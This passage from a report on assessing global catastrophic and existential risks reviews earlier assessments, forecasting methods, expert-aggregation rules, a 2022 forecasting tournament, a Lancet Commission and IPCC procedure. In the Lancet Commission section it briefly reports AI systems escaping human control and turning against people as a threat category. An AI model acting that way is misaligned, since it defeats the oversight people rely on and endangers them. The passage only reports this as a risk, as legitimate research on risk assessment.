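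The team began with 107 ideas from its own discussions, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016 and a joint session of FHI and CSER that June. It removed duplicates, ideas that were too vague and ideas that only one particular organisation could carry out. Each member then scored the rest alone, in random order, on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do and how much funding they already had. The team kept the 15 highest-scoring ideas and two others that represented neglected categories. It cut these 17 to six after further study, then to three after advice from specialists. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped with the choice, some at a workshop in the ministry in Helsinki. The report lists dozens of people who commented but no formal reviewers.

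This procedure is open enough for readers to see where it might have gone wrong. The Global Priorities Project admits that a group with a different outlook would probably have produced different ideas. One idea it dropped was a forecasting body for existential risk, either under the UN or independent, because it thought an existing research organisation could decide for itself how much forecasting to do. That reasoning looks less convincing now that one of the main such organisations has closed.

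The report's three final recommendations were modest. The first was to develop rules for research into solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The second was to develop international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics, because existing exercises mostly covered natural outbreaks, known germs and single countries or regions. The report noted that states planning together may have to reveal their biological defences, and might do so only to close allies. The third was for diplomats to draw attention to existential risk as a whole, through anything from training courses to a new UN office.

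Some of this agenda has since been taken up, though no evidence links this to the report. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to address solar geoengineering in 2019 and again in 2024, but withdrew its proposal both times for lack of agreement. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, ran an exercise on an engineered monkeypox virus with the Munich Security Conference. That year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote that an effort was warranted to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. But the World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics, which the report had urged donors to enlarge, closed in 2021 after criticism that it paid out too slowly.

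The Global Priorities Project warned that too many reports are ignored, but it addressed its own recommendations to the international community in general, so no particular office had to say whether it accepted them.

### A briefing note for the UN disaster office

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, maintain a catalogue of hazards, from floods to pesticides, with 302 entries in 2023. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which of these hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. Their seven-person team included staff of UNDRR and the Council, two CSER researchers and two people from the Simon Institute, which paid for the study's literature review and survey. UNDRR published the result as a briefing note.

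The team surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 of the responses. For each hazard, it calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could. Respondents were almost evenly divided on flash floods, with 38 saying they could escalate and 39 saying they could not. The team left out any hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement. It also held two online consultations, one before the survey in September 2022 and one after it in March 2023, where experts could challenge the approach and the results. Three named reviewers and 21 other experts commented on the note.

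The ten hazards include nuclear winter, deadly pandemics and gases from volcanic eruptions, as one would expect, but also harmful algal blooms and faults in internet-connected devices. They leave out asteroids. The scoring may explain some of this, because it measured how far respondents agreed, not how bad or how likely a disaster would be. If only five people answered on a hazard and all said yes, it would rank above one that 38 out of 40 had picked. Algal blooms can poison seafood and ruin fisheries, but the note doesn't explain how they could kill a tenth of humanity. The survey is reasonable evidence of what disaster specialists worry about, but much weaker evidence of which hazards are the most dangerous.

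Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue had no entry for climate change as a whole or for AI. Stauffer and colleagues added both as processes that make other hazards worse and suggested that their findings could inform the next edition of the catalogue.

UNDRR and the Council had commissioned Sundaram and Mani to review the literature as background for the note. The full review was not published until May 2025, two years after the note. Its acknowledgements list people at UNDRR, the Council and the Simon Institute who helped with drafting, but no separate panel of reviewers.

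Of these reports, the note had the most direct route into official work. UNDRR and the Council began to revise their catalogue in 2023, and the preliminary text of their *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) lists two people who wrote the note among its contributors. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), the new list has 281 hazards in eight types. The types are unchanged, so neither AI nor climate change has its own, although individual entries can cover parts of them.

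An official request can also bring in more people than any research centre in this field could call on by itself. More than 150 organisations provided 330 authors and reviewers for the revision.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's series

The Global Challenges Foundation, a private body, has published overviews of global catastrophic risks for about a decade, most recently in December 2025. It chooses the topics, pays for the work and publishes it. Five of the six people who wrote the report for Finland also wrote the foundation's 2016 edition. Later editions rely more on separate chapters by specialists in each danger.

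No government commissions the series or has to respond to it. Its clearest effect on an official document came in 2023, when the UNDRR briefing note adopted the 10% threshold from the 2016 edition. A definition can spread this way because other writers need one, whereas acting on a recommendation takes money or effort.

The foundation has also shown that a private donor can keep such a series going for years, which no university centre has done with a comparable report. But the editions are introductions for general readers and don't estimate the same quantities each time, so a government could not use them to tell whether the risk of a pandemic had risen since the previous edition.

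### Who does the research

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by how many references they shared and discarded irrelevant groups, which left 1,105 documents on ten themes. Output grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest subject, with climate change close behind.

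A few organisations account for much of this work. Many of the most prolific authors belong or belonged to CSER, FHI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote around 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific are women.

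The review by Sundaram and Mani gives a similar picture from a different database. The American and British share is large, and other European countries account for 38.8% of publications, southern and south-eastern Asia for 3.6% and South America for 3.4%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because an article with authors in several countries counts once for each.

These figures probably exaggerate the concentration somewhat. Sundaram and Mani describe their analysis as crude and limited to literature in English. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among those mainly dedicated to such risks. A Japanese or Chinese researcher who studies human survival under another name and in another language would not appear in the counts. Even so, better data seem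 very unlikely to raise Africa's 1.1% to anything near a fair share.

The gaps in subject matter are just as important for an assessment. Nuclear war did not emerge as a separate theme, and Jehn and colleagues found very little on ecosystem collapse and nothing on great-power conflict from this point of view. Other researchers have studied nuclear winter for decades, but most do not use the field's terms or cite its literature. The search even missed Jehn's own study on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it contains neither search phrase. Much of the technical work on AI is also missing because it appears on internet forums.

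The field also depends on a small number of donors. Tallinn's money helped to start CSER. Open Philanthropy, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna gave away much of their fortune, awarded FHI about £13 million in 2018. A philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became one of the field's largest donors within months of its launch in 2022, and disappeared when the exchange went bankrupt that November. Such donors have paid for work that governments neglected. But if two or three of them lose interest or lose their money, several centres run short of funds at once, and researchers may hesitate to publish work the donors would dislike.

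### The case against the field's approach

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, ran into this last problem with *Democratising Risk*, a critique she wrote in 2021 with Luke Kemp of CSER. By her account, some senior colleagues tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders, but the paper did come out. Some steps in its argument are better supported than others.

Cremer and Kemp start by claiming that one school of thought, the "techno-utopian approach", has shaped the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits), total utilitarianism (the view that a world is better the more well-being it contains in total) and strong longtermism (the view that the effects of today's choices on the far future matter most). This is a fair description of the field's early years. Jehn and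 colleagues, who include Kemp, found that general and philosophical work dominated until about 2010. Since then, research has spread into subjects such as food supply and pandemics, where an author may not need a view on transhumanism. But newer articles still tend to cite the founding texts, probably for their definitions, so the early ideas persist even though they no longer dominate the field.

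The next claim is that few people share these values and that the researchers are unrepresentative of the humanity whose future they discuss. The figures on countries and gender support the second part of this claim, but they don't show what the researchers believe. A British man who studies volcanoes, for example, may be no more of a transhumanist than a farmer in Kenya. Someone would have to survey the field's members to find out how common the techno-utopian outlook is.

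Cremer and Kemp argue that values enter the analysis through the definitions. If humanity's potential includes settling other planets with enormous numbers of people, a civilisation that lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but never left it would have suffered an existential catastrophe. A famine that killed three billion people would not count as one if the survivors recovered. Many people would find that ranking absurd, and they could reject it without getting any facts wrong.

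An assessment can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing a different definition. The UNDRR briefing note, for example, uses the same definition as Sundaram and Mani, which does not mention potential. Most of the practical measures don't depend on the disputed values either. Baum and his co-authors have argued that concern for the near future is enough to justify most of them. A foreign ministry could therefore pay for better pandemic plans without taking a position on space settlement.

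Critics also argue that the field's methods cannot correct for its researchers' values. Researchers have often ranked hazards one by one and attached rough probabilities to events that have never happened, which leaves plenty of room for their own preferences. Several people in the field agree with much of this. Simon Beard and others at CSER examined how researchers estimate such probabilities, and concluded that some methods were clearly better than others and that the field often relied on the poor ones. More recent studies have improved on this by paying closer attention to vulnerability and to how people respond, but any forecast of an unprecedented event still depends on judgement.

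Finally, Cremer and Kemp warn that advice from such a field could do harm. They are particularly worried by Bostrom's suggestion that very intrusive surveillance might one day be the only protection against a technology that lets a single person destroy civilisation. Bostrom was analysing what such a world would require, and did not recommend that states build the system now. The report for Finland, from a group close to him, makes much milder proposals. It considers making reckless exposure of humanity to extinction an international crime, but does not recommend it. Still, a state that wanted more surveillance could quote Bostrom's conclusion and leave out the conditions he attached to it.

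Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should become more diverse, study how people might die out separately from the ethics of extinction, and give the public more say over what is at stake. The argument for separating facts from values is strong. Ordinary citizens have no special ability to estimate how much soot a burning city produces, though more diverse experts could still get the figure wrong. Whether a stable dictatorship is as bad as extinction is a question of values, and physicists have no special authority to decide it. Researchers could estimate how likely each outcome is and leave people with a political mandate to rank how bad the outcomes are.

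### How the centres could produce a regular assessment

A group of centres could start with a contract from an organisation that wants the answers, such as a UN body or several governments acting together. The contract would fix the questions, the definitions and the date of the next edition, and would let the centres publish without the client's approval. No centre should hold the contract alone, given what happened at Oxford. Four or five centres, including at least one in Africa and one in Asia, could share the work and agree in advance who would take over the data and staff if one of them closed. Governments should provide some of the money so that the work does not depend entirely on the field's few private donors.

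The centres would then gather the evidence. Searching only for the field's own terms would miss too much of it, so for each hazard they should first ask specialists which studies matter, including climate scientists who model nuclear winter and agronomists who have never used the phrase "existential risk", and only then run a systematic search. They should publish any background reviews and a list of what they searched and excluded alongside the assessment. Some evidence will remain unavailable. The Global Priorities Project dropped the idea of testing institutions for weak points partly because it would have needed classified information. The centres would have no access to war plans either, and they should say where this matters to their conclusions.

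When the evidence is thin, the centres have to ask experts for their judgement. The UNDRR survey shows why a yes or no answer to "could this escalate?" is not enough. Experts should answer separate questions about how likely an event is within a stated period, how many people it would kill and by what route, and how confident they are. Turning these answers into usable probabilities is difficult, but some precautions are simple. Five answers are too few to rank a hazard, and the respondents for each hazard should include people who know it well and people who can compare it with other dangers.

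Independent review would be hard to arrange because the field is small. Lalitha Sundaram is an author of the UNDRR note, the Cambridge review and the bibliometric study. Kemp is an author of the bibliometric study, the critique of the field, and the 2020 survey of how the world governs these risks. People who have written so much together are poorly placed to check each other's work, though there is nothing improper in their collaboration. Each chapter should therefore have at least two reviewers from outside the participating centres, including a specialist in the hazard with no connection to existential risk research. The centres should publish the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and let a reviewer who still disagrees add a short dissent.

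The last step is to deliver the assessment to a named recipient who has promised to answer it. The United States provides a partial model. RAND produced its assessment, which looked roughly 30 years ahead, in response to a law, so an authority was waiting to receive it. Britain provides another, because the government normally replies in writing to reports from parliamentary committees. The recipient of an international assessment could promise to state within six months which findings it accepts, what it will do about them and which it rejects. The next edition would open by comparing those promises with what had happened since.

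## How can the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe be assessed?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. No such record exists for human extinction or a nuclear war between great powers, yet researchers regularly publish probabilities for both. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to produce these estimates in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020). They compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, usability for researchers with little money, and usefulness for policy, and found that none was best for every purpose.

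### Counting past events

The simplest method is to count how often something has happened and assume it will continue at about the same rate. Pandemics have a long enough history to try this. *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) reports an estimated 23% chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 within a decade, or about 2.6% a year if the risk is constant.

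With nuclear war between great powers there is nothing to count. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, so the record consists of 77 years without such a war. Statisticians can still work out the highest yearly probability that fits this record reasonably well (at the usual 95% level):

highest plausible yearly probability ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without the event

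For 77 years, this gives roughly 4% a year. The true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 4%, and the two extremes would call for very different policies.

Near misses provide some evidence about the likelihood of nuclear war. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an expert group that reported in October 2026, counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. That is about one close call every three years. Calculating a probability of war from this rate also requires an estimate of how often a close call would end in war. If one in a hundred would, the yearly risk is about 0.3%, and if one in a thousand would, it is about 0.03%. A list of close calls can't settle which estimate is right, because none of them led to war.

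*When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a recent statistical model based on the documented close calls, puts the yearly hazard at roughly 0.1% to 1% for a civilisation that keeps its nuclear forces on high alert. Over the 74 years to 2100, a constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives a cumulative probability of about 7%, and 1% a year gives about 52%. The hazard may not be constant, though. The model suggests that it fell substantially after the Cold War, but too few years have passed since then to say much about its present level.

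The risk of extinction is also hard to judge from the historical record because only survivors can consult it. They would find no past extinction of humanity whether their ancestors had been safe or merely lucky. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded that humanity's 200,000 years of survival are still informative about natural hazards. They put the yearly chance of extinction from all such hazards together at almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. This is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes but has no bearing on nuclear weapons or AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

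### Building an estimate from its parts

Some parts of an unprecedented catastrophe may have precedents. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but physicists have measured how smoke from large wildfires behaves in the stratosphere, and agronomists know how wheat responds to cold. Lili Xia and colleagues combined this kind of knowledge in a 2022 model and estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could lead to more than five billion deaths, mostly from hunger. Such a model requires well-understood processes and data to test each one against. It also estimates only the consequences of a war, not how likely the war is.

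Engineers estimate the chance of the triggering event with a fault tree. They start from the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose that a war by mistake requires a serious false alarm (one every ten years), a failure to recognise it in time (5%) and a leader who then orders a launch (10%). All three numbers are invented for illustration. The yearly probability is

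0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The tree is useful because it shows where to intervene. For example, halving the chance that officers misread an alarm halves the risk. But errors in the probabilities multiply too. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anything from one in 54,000 to one in 74. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they are unlikely to be. In a crisis, an officer is more likely to believe a false alarm and a leader is more likely to launch. Finally, the tree leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

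For very small probabilities, the chance that the analysis itself is wrong can matter more than its result. *Probing the improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, makes this point in discussing the safety of particle accelerators. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory behind it is wrong. If the chance of disaster would then be one in 10,000, the possible error contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. A tiny probability for an unprecedented event therefore deserves little trust unless the people who calculated it also explain how sure they are of their method.

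### Asking people

Every method so far leaves gaps that someone has to fill with judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting that judgement. The organisers choose specialists, give them the same evidence and ask each for a probability and a range. The specialists then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. Some versions, such as the mathematician Roger Cooke's, first test the experts with questions from their field to which the organisers already know the answers. The organisers later give more weight to the estimates of experts who did well on the test, including at judging how sure to be of their answers.

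Forecasters need to be tested on questions that resemble the one they are meant to assess. A volcanologist who predicts next month's eruptions well has a skill that probably helps in predicting larger ones. It is much less clear what an AI researcher could predict correctly today that would prove good judgement about human extinction in 2090.

A survey is of little use if its questions are vague, however good the experts are. CNN's *The people paid to spot risks see high chance of ‘global catastrophe’* (2024) describes a World Economic Forum survey of 1,490 risk experts, mostly from business. Nearly two-thirds expected an "elevated chance of global catastrophes" within ten years. The Forum did not define a global catastrophe, and its definition of a global risk included damage to a significant share of the world's economic output. One respondent may have been thinking of a deep recession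 and another of nuclear war, so their agreement means very little.

In forecasting tournaments, many people forecast the answers to the same precisely worded questions, the organisers score them as events unfold, and those with the best records become known as superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, popularised the term after research funded by US intelligence found that a small group of volunteers consistently beat their peers. Most of the questions in that research resolved within about a year. Participants in a tournament about the year 2100 can't get feedback that quickly, and good short-range forecasters may or may not be good at longer ranges.

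### Five experts and three averages

Assessors have to combine the experts' estimates, and the rule they choose can change the result more than another year of research would. If five experts put the chance of some catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the mean is about 5.3% and the median is 1%.

The mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five, which is 5.3%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The third rule uses odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20%, for example, becomes odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The geometric mean of the five odds is the fifth root of their product, about 0.0146, which is a probability of about 1.4%.

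A newspaper could therefore report the same five opinions as a risk of one in 19, one in 69 or one in 100. If one expert changes position, the effect on the result also depends on the rule.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest expert moves from 20% to 40% | Lowest expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

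When experts' probability estimates are combined by taking the mean, one very high estimate can raise the result a lot, while one very low estimate hardly changes it. The geometric mean of odds is strongly affected by estimates very close to zero, and a single estimate of zero would make the combined estimate zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which limits the influence of cranks but also of the one expert who has noticed something important.

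The right rule for combining experts' estimates depends partly on why the experts disagree. The mean makes sense if one of them has the correct theory and nobody knows which, and it is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths. If they all share roughly the same evidence and differ because of random errors, the median or the geometric mean of odds is probably better. The geometric mean of odds has done well on short-term questions, but nobody can test any of these rules against outcomes for extinction. Assessors should choose their main rule before they see the estimates, and publish the individual estimates so that readers can apply a different rule.

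### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that Tetlock co-founded, made the largest attempt to apply these methods to extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

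The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they based part of the reward on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about the arguments, but it measures how well they know each other's opinions and can't establish whose forecasts are right.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI, while the AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

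The superforecasters and experts debated for months and could earn money for persuasive arguments, but the gap between their estimates hardly narrowed. This was the tournament's most surprising finding, because people who share evidence and take each other seriously should move closer to agreement. The superforecasters may have doubted that the experts were a representative sample, because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to study the question. The experts may have thought that the superforecasters relied too much on historical patterns when history offers little help. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they don't settle which group's estimate is better.

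The institute tried again with a smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the question. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups were much closer on the probability of a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it could do damage.

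By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term forecasts from 2022. Overall, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The 2022 estimates therefore used assumptions about AI that were soon out of date. But people who forecast well in the short term did not clearly favour high or low estimates of extinction risk, so the scores can't be used to decide which group to believe about 2100.

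### The Lancet Commission

Four years after the tournament, its numbers reappeared in a major health assessment by a Lancet Commission. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington announced the commission in December 2022 (IHME, 2022). Christopher Murray, the institute's director, and Natalia Kanem, then head of the UN Population Fund, led it. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* lists 35 commissioners from various fields. They planned to present their report at the Munich Security Conference in February, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, but launched it in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

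The commissioners started with hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists their three criteria: the scale of the harm to health, the availability of data for modelling it, and whether governments could realistically act on the threat. The Commission used an analysis of 204 countries and territories by Murray's institute to model a plausible best and worst future for each threat between 2025 and 2100, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). The difference between the two futures is the harm that policy could avoid. The Commission expressed it in disability-adjusted life years, the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death, of which Covid-19 caused about 500 million.

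Obesity accounts for the most avoidable years lost, at 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment (16.1 billion) and income inequality (13.8 billion). Malicious use of AI accounts for 10.4 billion, nuclear conflict for 9.35 billion and climate change for 1.89 billion. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, warns against adding these figures together, because the same person's ill health can count under several threats.

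The Commission named nuclear conflict and malicious AI as the two threats with "extinction potential", despite their low probability. It included nuclear conflict because worldwide famine could follow. Under malicious AI, it listed new biological weapons, AI-controlled nuclear weapons and attacks on hospitals and banks, as well as AI systems that escape human control and turn against people. Most readers would not call that last case malicious use, so the label is narrower than the threats it covers.

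A common unit usefully makes very different problems comparable, but it works badly for extinction. The nuclear estimate includes 133 million avoidable deaths, and The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* reports that this already takes account of how likely a war is. The figure would be the same for a war that was certain to happen and killed 133 million people as for a 2.7% chance of one that killed five billion, but a government would prepare for these two cases in very different ways. The count also ends in 2100, so it leaves out everyone whom an extinction would prevent from being born later. Giving the two threats a category of their own is a sensible way round this, and an editorial in *The Lancet* denied that the aim was to rank the threats at all.

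The Commission's selection of dangers was also inconsistent. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", the hypothetical mirror-image cells that worry the Bulletin's board, because nobody has made it and it is too early to estimate its likelihood. But it included AI, although a worldwide AI catastrophe would also be unprecedented, probably partly because a forecasting tournament had already produced numbers for it. If so, whether a danger made the list depended partly on whether someone had asked forecasters about it a few years earlier. The climate figure, which compares 1.8°C of warming with 4.4°C, similarly leaves out drought and displacement because they are harder to measure, and covers only direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution.

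*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traced the Commission's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. The estimates match the tournament's published medians, as do the 2.1% and 12% for an AI catastrophe in other press coverage. The forecasters submitted these numbers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but readers of a report from October 2026 will naturally take them for current opinion.

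An update could move the estimates in either direction. Faster progress should raise the estimates of anyone who thinks more capable systems are more dangerous, but someone impressed by new safeguards might lower theirs. Anderson compares the old figures with recent remarks from the industry, including one by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. This is a sign that some well-informed people are much more worried than the 2022 medians suggest. But it is one person's estimate, and people who speak publicly about extinction are not a random sample of AI researchers. Only a new round with the same questions would show how opinion has changed.

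The choice between the two groups matters as much as the date. The Commission's nuclear figures work out at about 70 healthy years lost per death. At that rate, the death of all eight billion people alive today would mean the loss of 560 billion healthy years. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4% gives about 2.2 billion, close to the figure for climate change. Using the experts' 3% gives about 17 billion, slightly more than the figure for low educational attainment. This rough calculation is simpler than the Commission's own method and leaves out AI disasters short of extinction, but it shows that a single headline figure for AI depends heavily on whose judgement is used. CNN reports that the Commission acknowledged "wide divergence" among the forecasters.

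The Commission also wants the exercise repeated, and one of its three recommendations is a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to track the dangers. Regular independent reassessment would address the problem of outdated numbers if the monitor also pays for new forecasts.

### RAND and the American law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the yearly defence law, required the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk. Congress asked for experts' estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and for the same kind of estimates for individual threats where these were feasible and credible. It also asked the assessors to explain what limited their ability to judge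 the risks and to forecast whether the risks would rise or fall over the next ten years.

In its 2024 report, the research organisation RAND assessed six threats mainly by describing how each could lead to a catastrophe, how bad it could be, how good the evidence is and which way the risk is moving, rather than by listing probabilities. It concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. Its reasons included the speed of technological change, weak international coordination and the way the threats affect one another.

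Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions have left a geological record from which their frequency can be estimated, but the chance of a disaster caused by AI depends on inventions and political decisions that haven't happened yet. Decision analysts, many of them at RAND, speak of "deep uncertainty" when people can't agree on the right model, on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. It can then be more productive to look for measures that would help under a wide range of assumptions. Food reserves, for example, would be useful whether the yearly risk of a worldwide harvest failure is 0.01% or 1%.

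A report without probabilities gives a finance ministry little help in deciding how much to spend. A minister who funds pandemic preparation before volcano research has judged how likely each catastrophe is, even if nobody wrote the judgement down. Verbal descriptions of likelihood are also less clear than they look. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Describing a risk as "rising" is also unclear, since a risk could double from one in a million or from one in ten.

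RAND's approach seems better for explaining a threat and choosing precautions, and numerical estimates are better for comparing threats and finding out later who was right. An international assessment should use both, as long as it doesn't present the numbers on their own.

### How to report disagreement and confidence

Assessors first need to separate how likely an event is from how much anyone knows about it. The IPCC uses a different scale for each. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. The distinction matters even more for rare events. Suppose two panels both report a median of 1%, but members' answers range from 0.8% to 1.2% in one and from 0.01% to 30% in the other. The first result is a reasonable starting point for a budget, if the evidence behind it is sound, while the second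 is mainly a reason to find out what the panel disagrees about.

A report can put all this in a short standard entry for each question. The entry for AI, using the tournament's figures, might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 by 2100? |
| Estimates | Superforecasters 0.4%, AI experts 3% (medians) |
| Date of the estimates | October 2022 |
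| Evidence | No precedent; judgement about future technology |
| Confidence | Low |
| Main disagreement | How soon very capable AI arrives, and how far past technologies are a guide to it |
| Needed next | A new round with the same wording and some of the same people |

Readers of this would not mistake 3% for a measurement, or for an estimate made in 2026. The full report should also print every individual answer, without names, because two medians may not show whether everyone said 3% or the group split between people near zero and people near 20%.

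Merging the two groups' estimates into one number would be a mistake in this case, because the result would depend on how many of each group the organisers had invited. Weighting the groups equally would give 1.7%, the mean of 0.4% and 3%, which might not be any participant's estimate. If a government needs one figure for a calculation, the assessors can run the calculation once with each group's figure and show whether the decision changes. Often it won't, because a cheap measure may be worth taking even at 0.4%, and an extremely expensive one may not be worth it even at 3%.

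Assessors should also ask both groups for forecasts that can be checked before the next edition, such as whether an AI system will pass a specified test of dangerous biological knowledge. The experience of 2025 suggests that scoring these forecasts won't settle who is right about extinction, but it would show which assumptions have already failed. Assessors could then ask everyone who relied on those assumptions to estimate again.

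## How would an intergovernmental panel on catastrophic risks work?

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, is the best-known attempt to have governments commission, check and endorse a scientific assessment. In 2023 two researchers proposed a similar panel for every danger that could destroy civilisation. Their proposal changes how governments vote but keeps much of the IPCC's procedure, so the IPCC's record is a good guide to how the new panel might fare.

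### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year. A group of seven experts had been advising on greenhouse gases since 1986, but it had no member governments. In *Aspiring to consensus*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea (2025), quotes a researcher who found that this group had left remarkably little trace in writing about climate science and policy.

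The IPCC, which has 195 member states, does no research of its own. Its authors read the published studies, judge how strong the evidence is and summarise what it shows. They have to stay neutral on policy, so they can estimate what a carbon tax would do but can't recommend one. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and a third covers ways of limiting it.

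Work on a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member states then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's bureau, a committee that the governments elect, chooses among them. The IPCC's procedures (2013) call for a range of scientific views among the authors and normally at least two people from developing countries. Authors receive no fee.

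At the IPCC, experts comment on the first draft of a report, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot also be authors or reviewers of the same material. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The IPCC's schedule for a special report on cities suggests how long such a panel might take to produce a report. The IPCC chose the authors in December 2024, and governments are due to approve the summary 27 months later, in March 2027. The two main rounds of review lasted eight weeks each. A full assessment, with three large reports and a synthesis, takes five to seven years.

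At the end, government delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors check that any change is scientifically sound and agrees with the chapters. The IPCC (2024) calls this step "approval". Governments only "accept" the chapters themselves, which means they consider them balanced without agreeing to each sentence. In March 2023, delegates took about a week to approve the summary of the latest synthesis report and finished 49 hours late, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

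IPCC delegates decide by consensus, although the rules don't give any state a formal veto. The panel's governing principles (2013) require members to use "all best endeavours" to agree. If they can't agree on a report, states may have their differing views recorded. The WMO's general regulations, which allow votes, apply when members can't agree on a matter of procedure.

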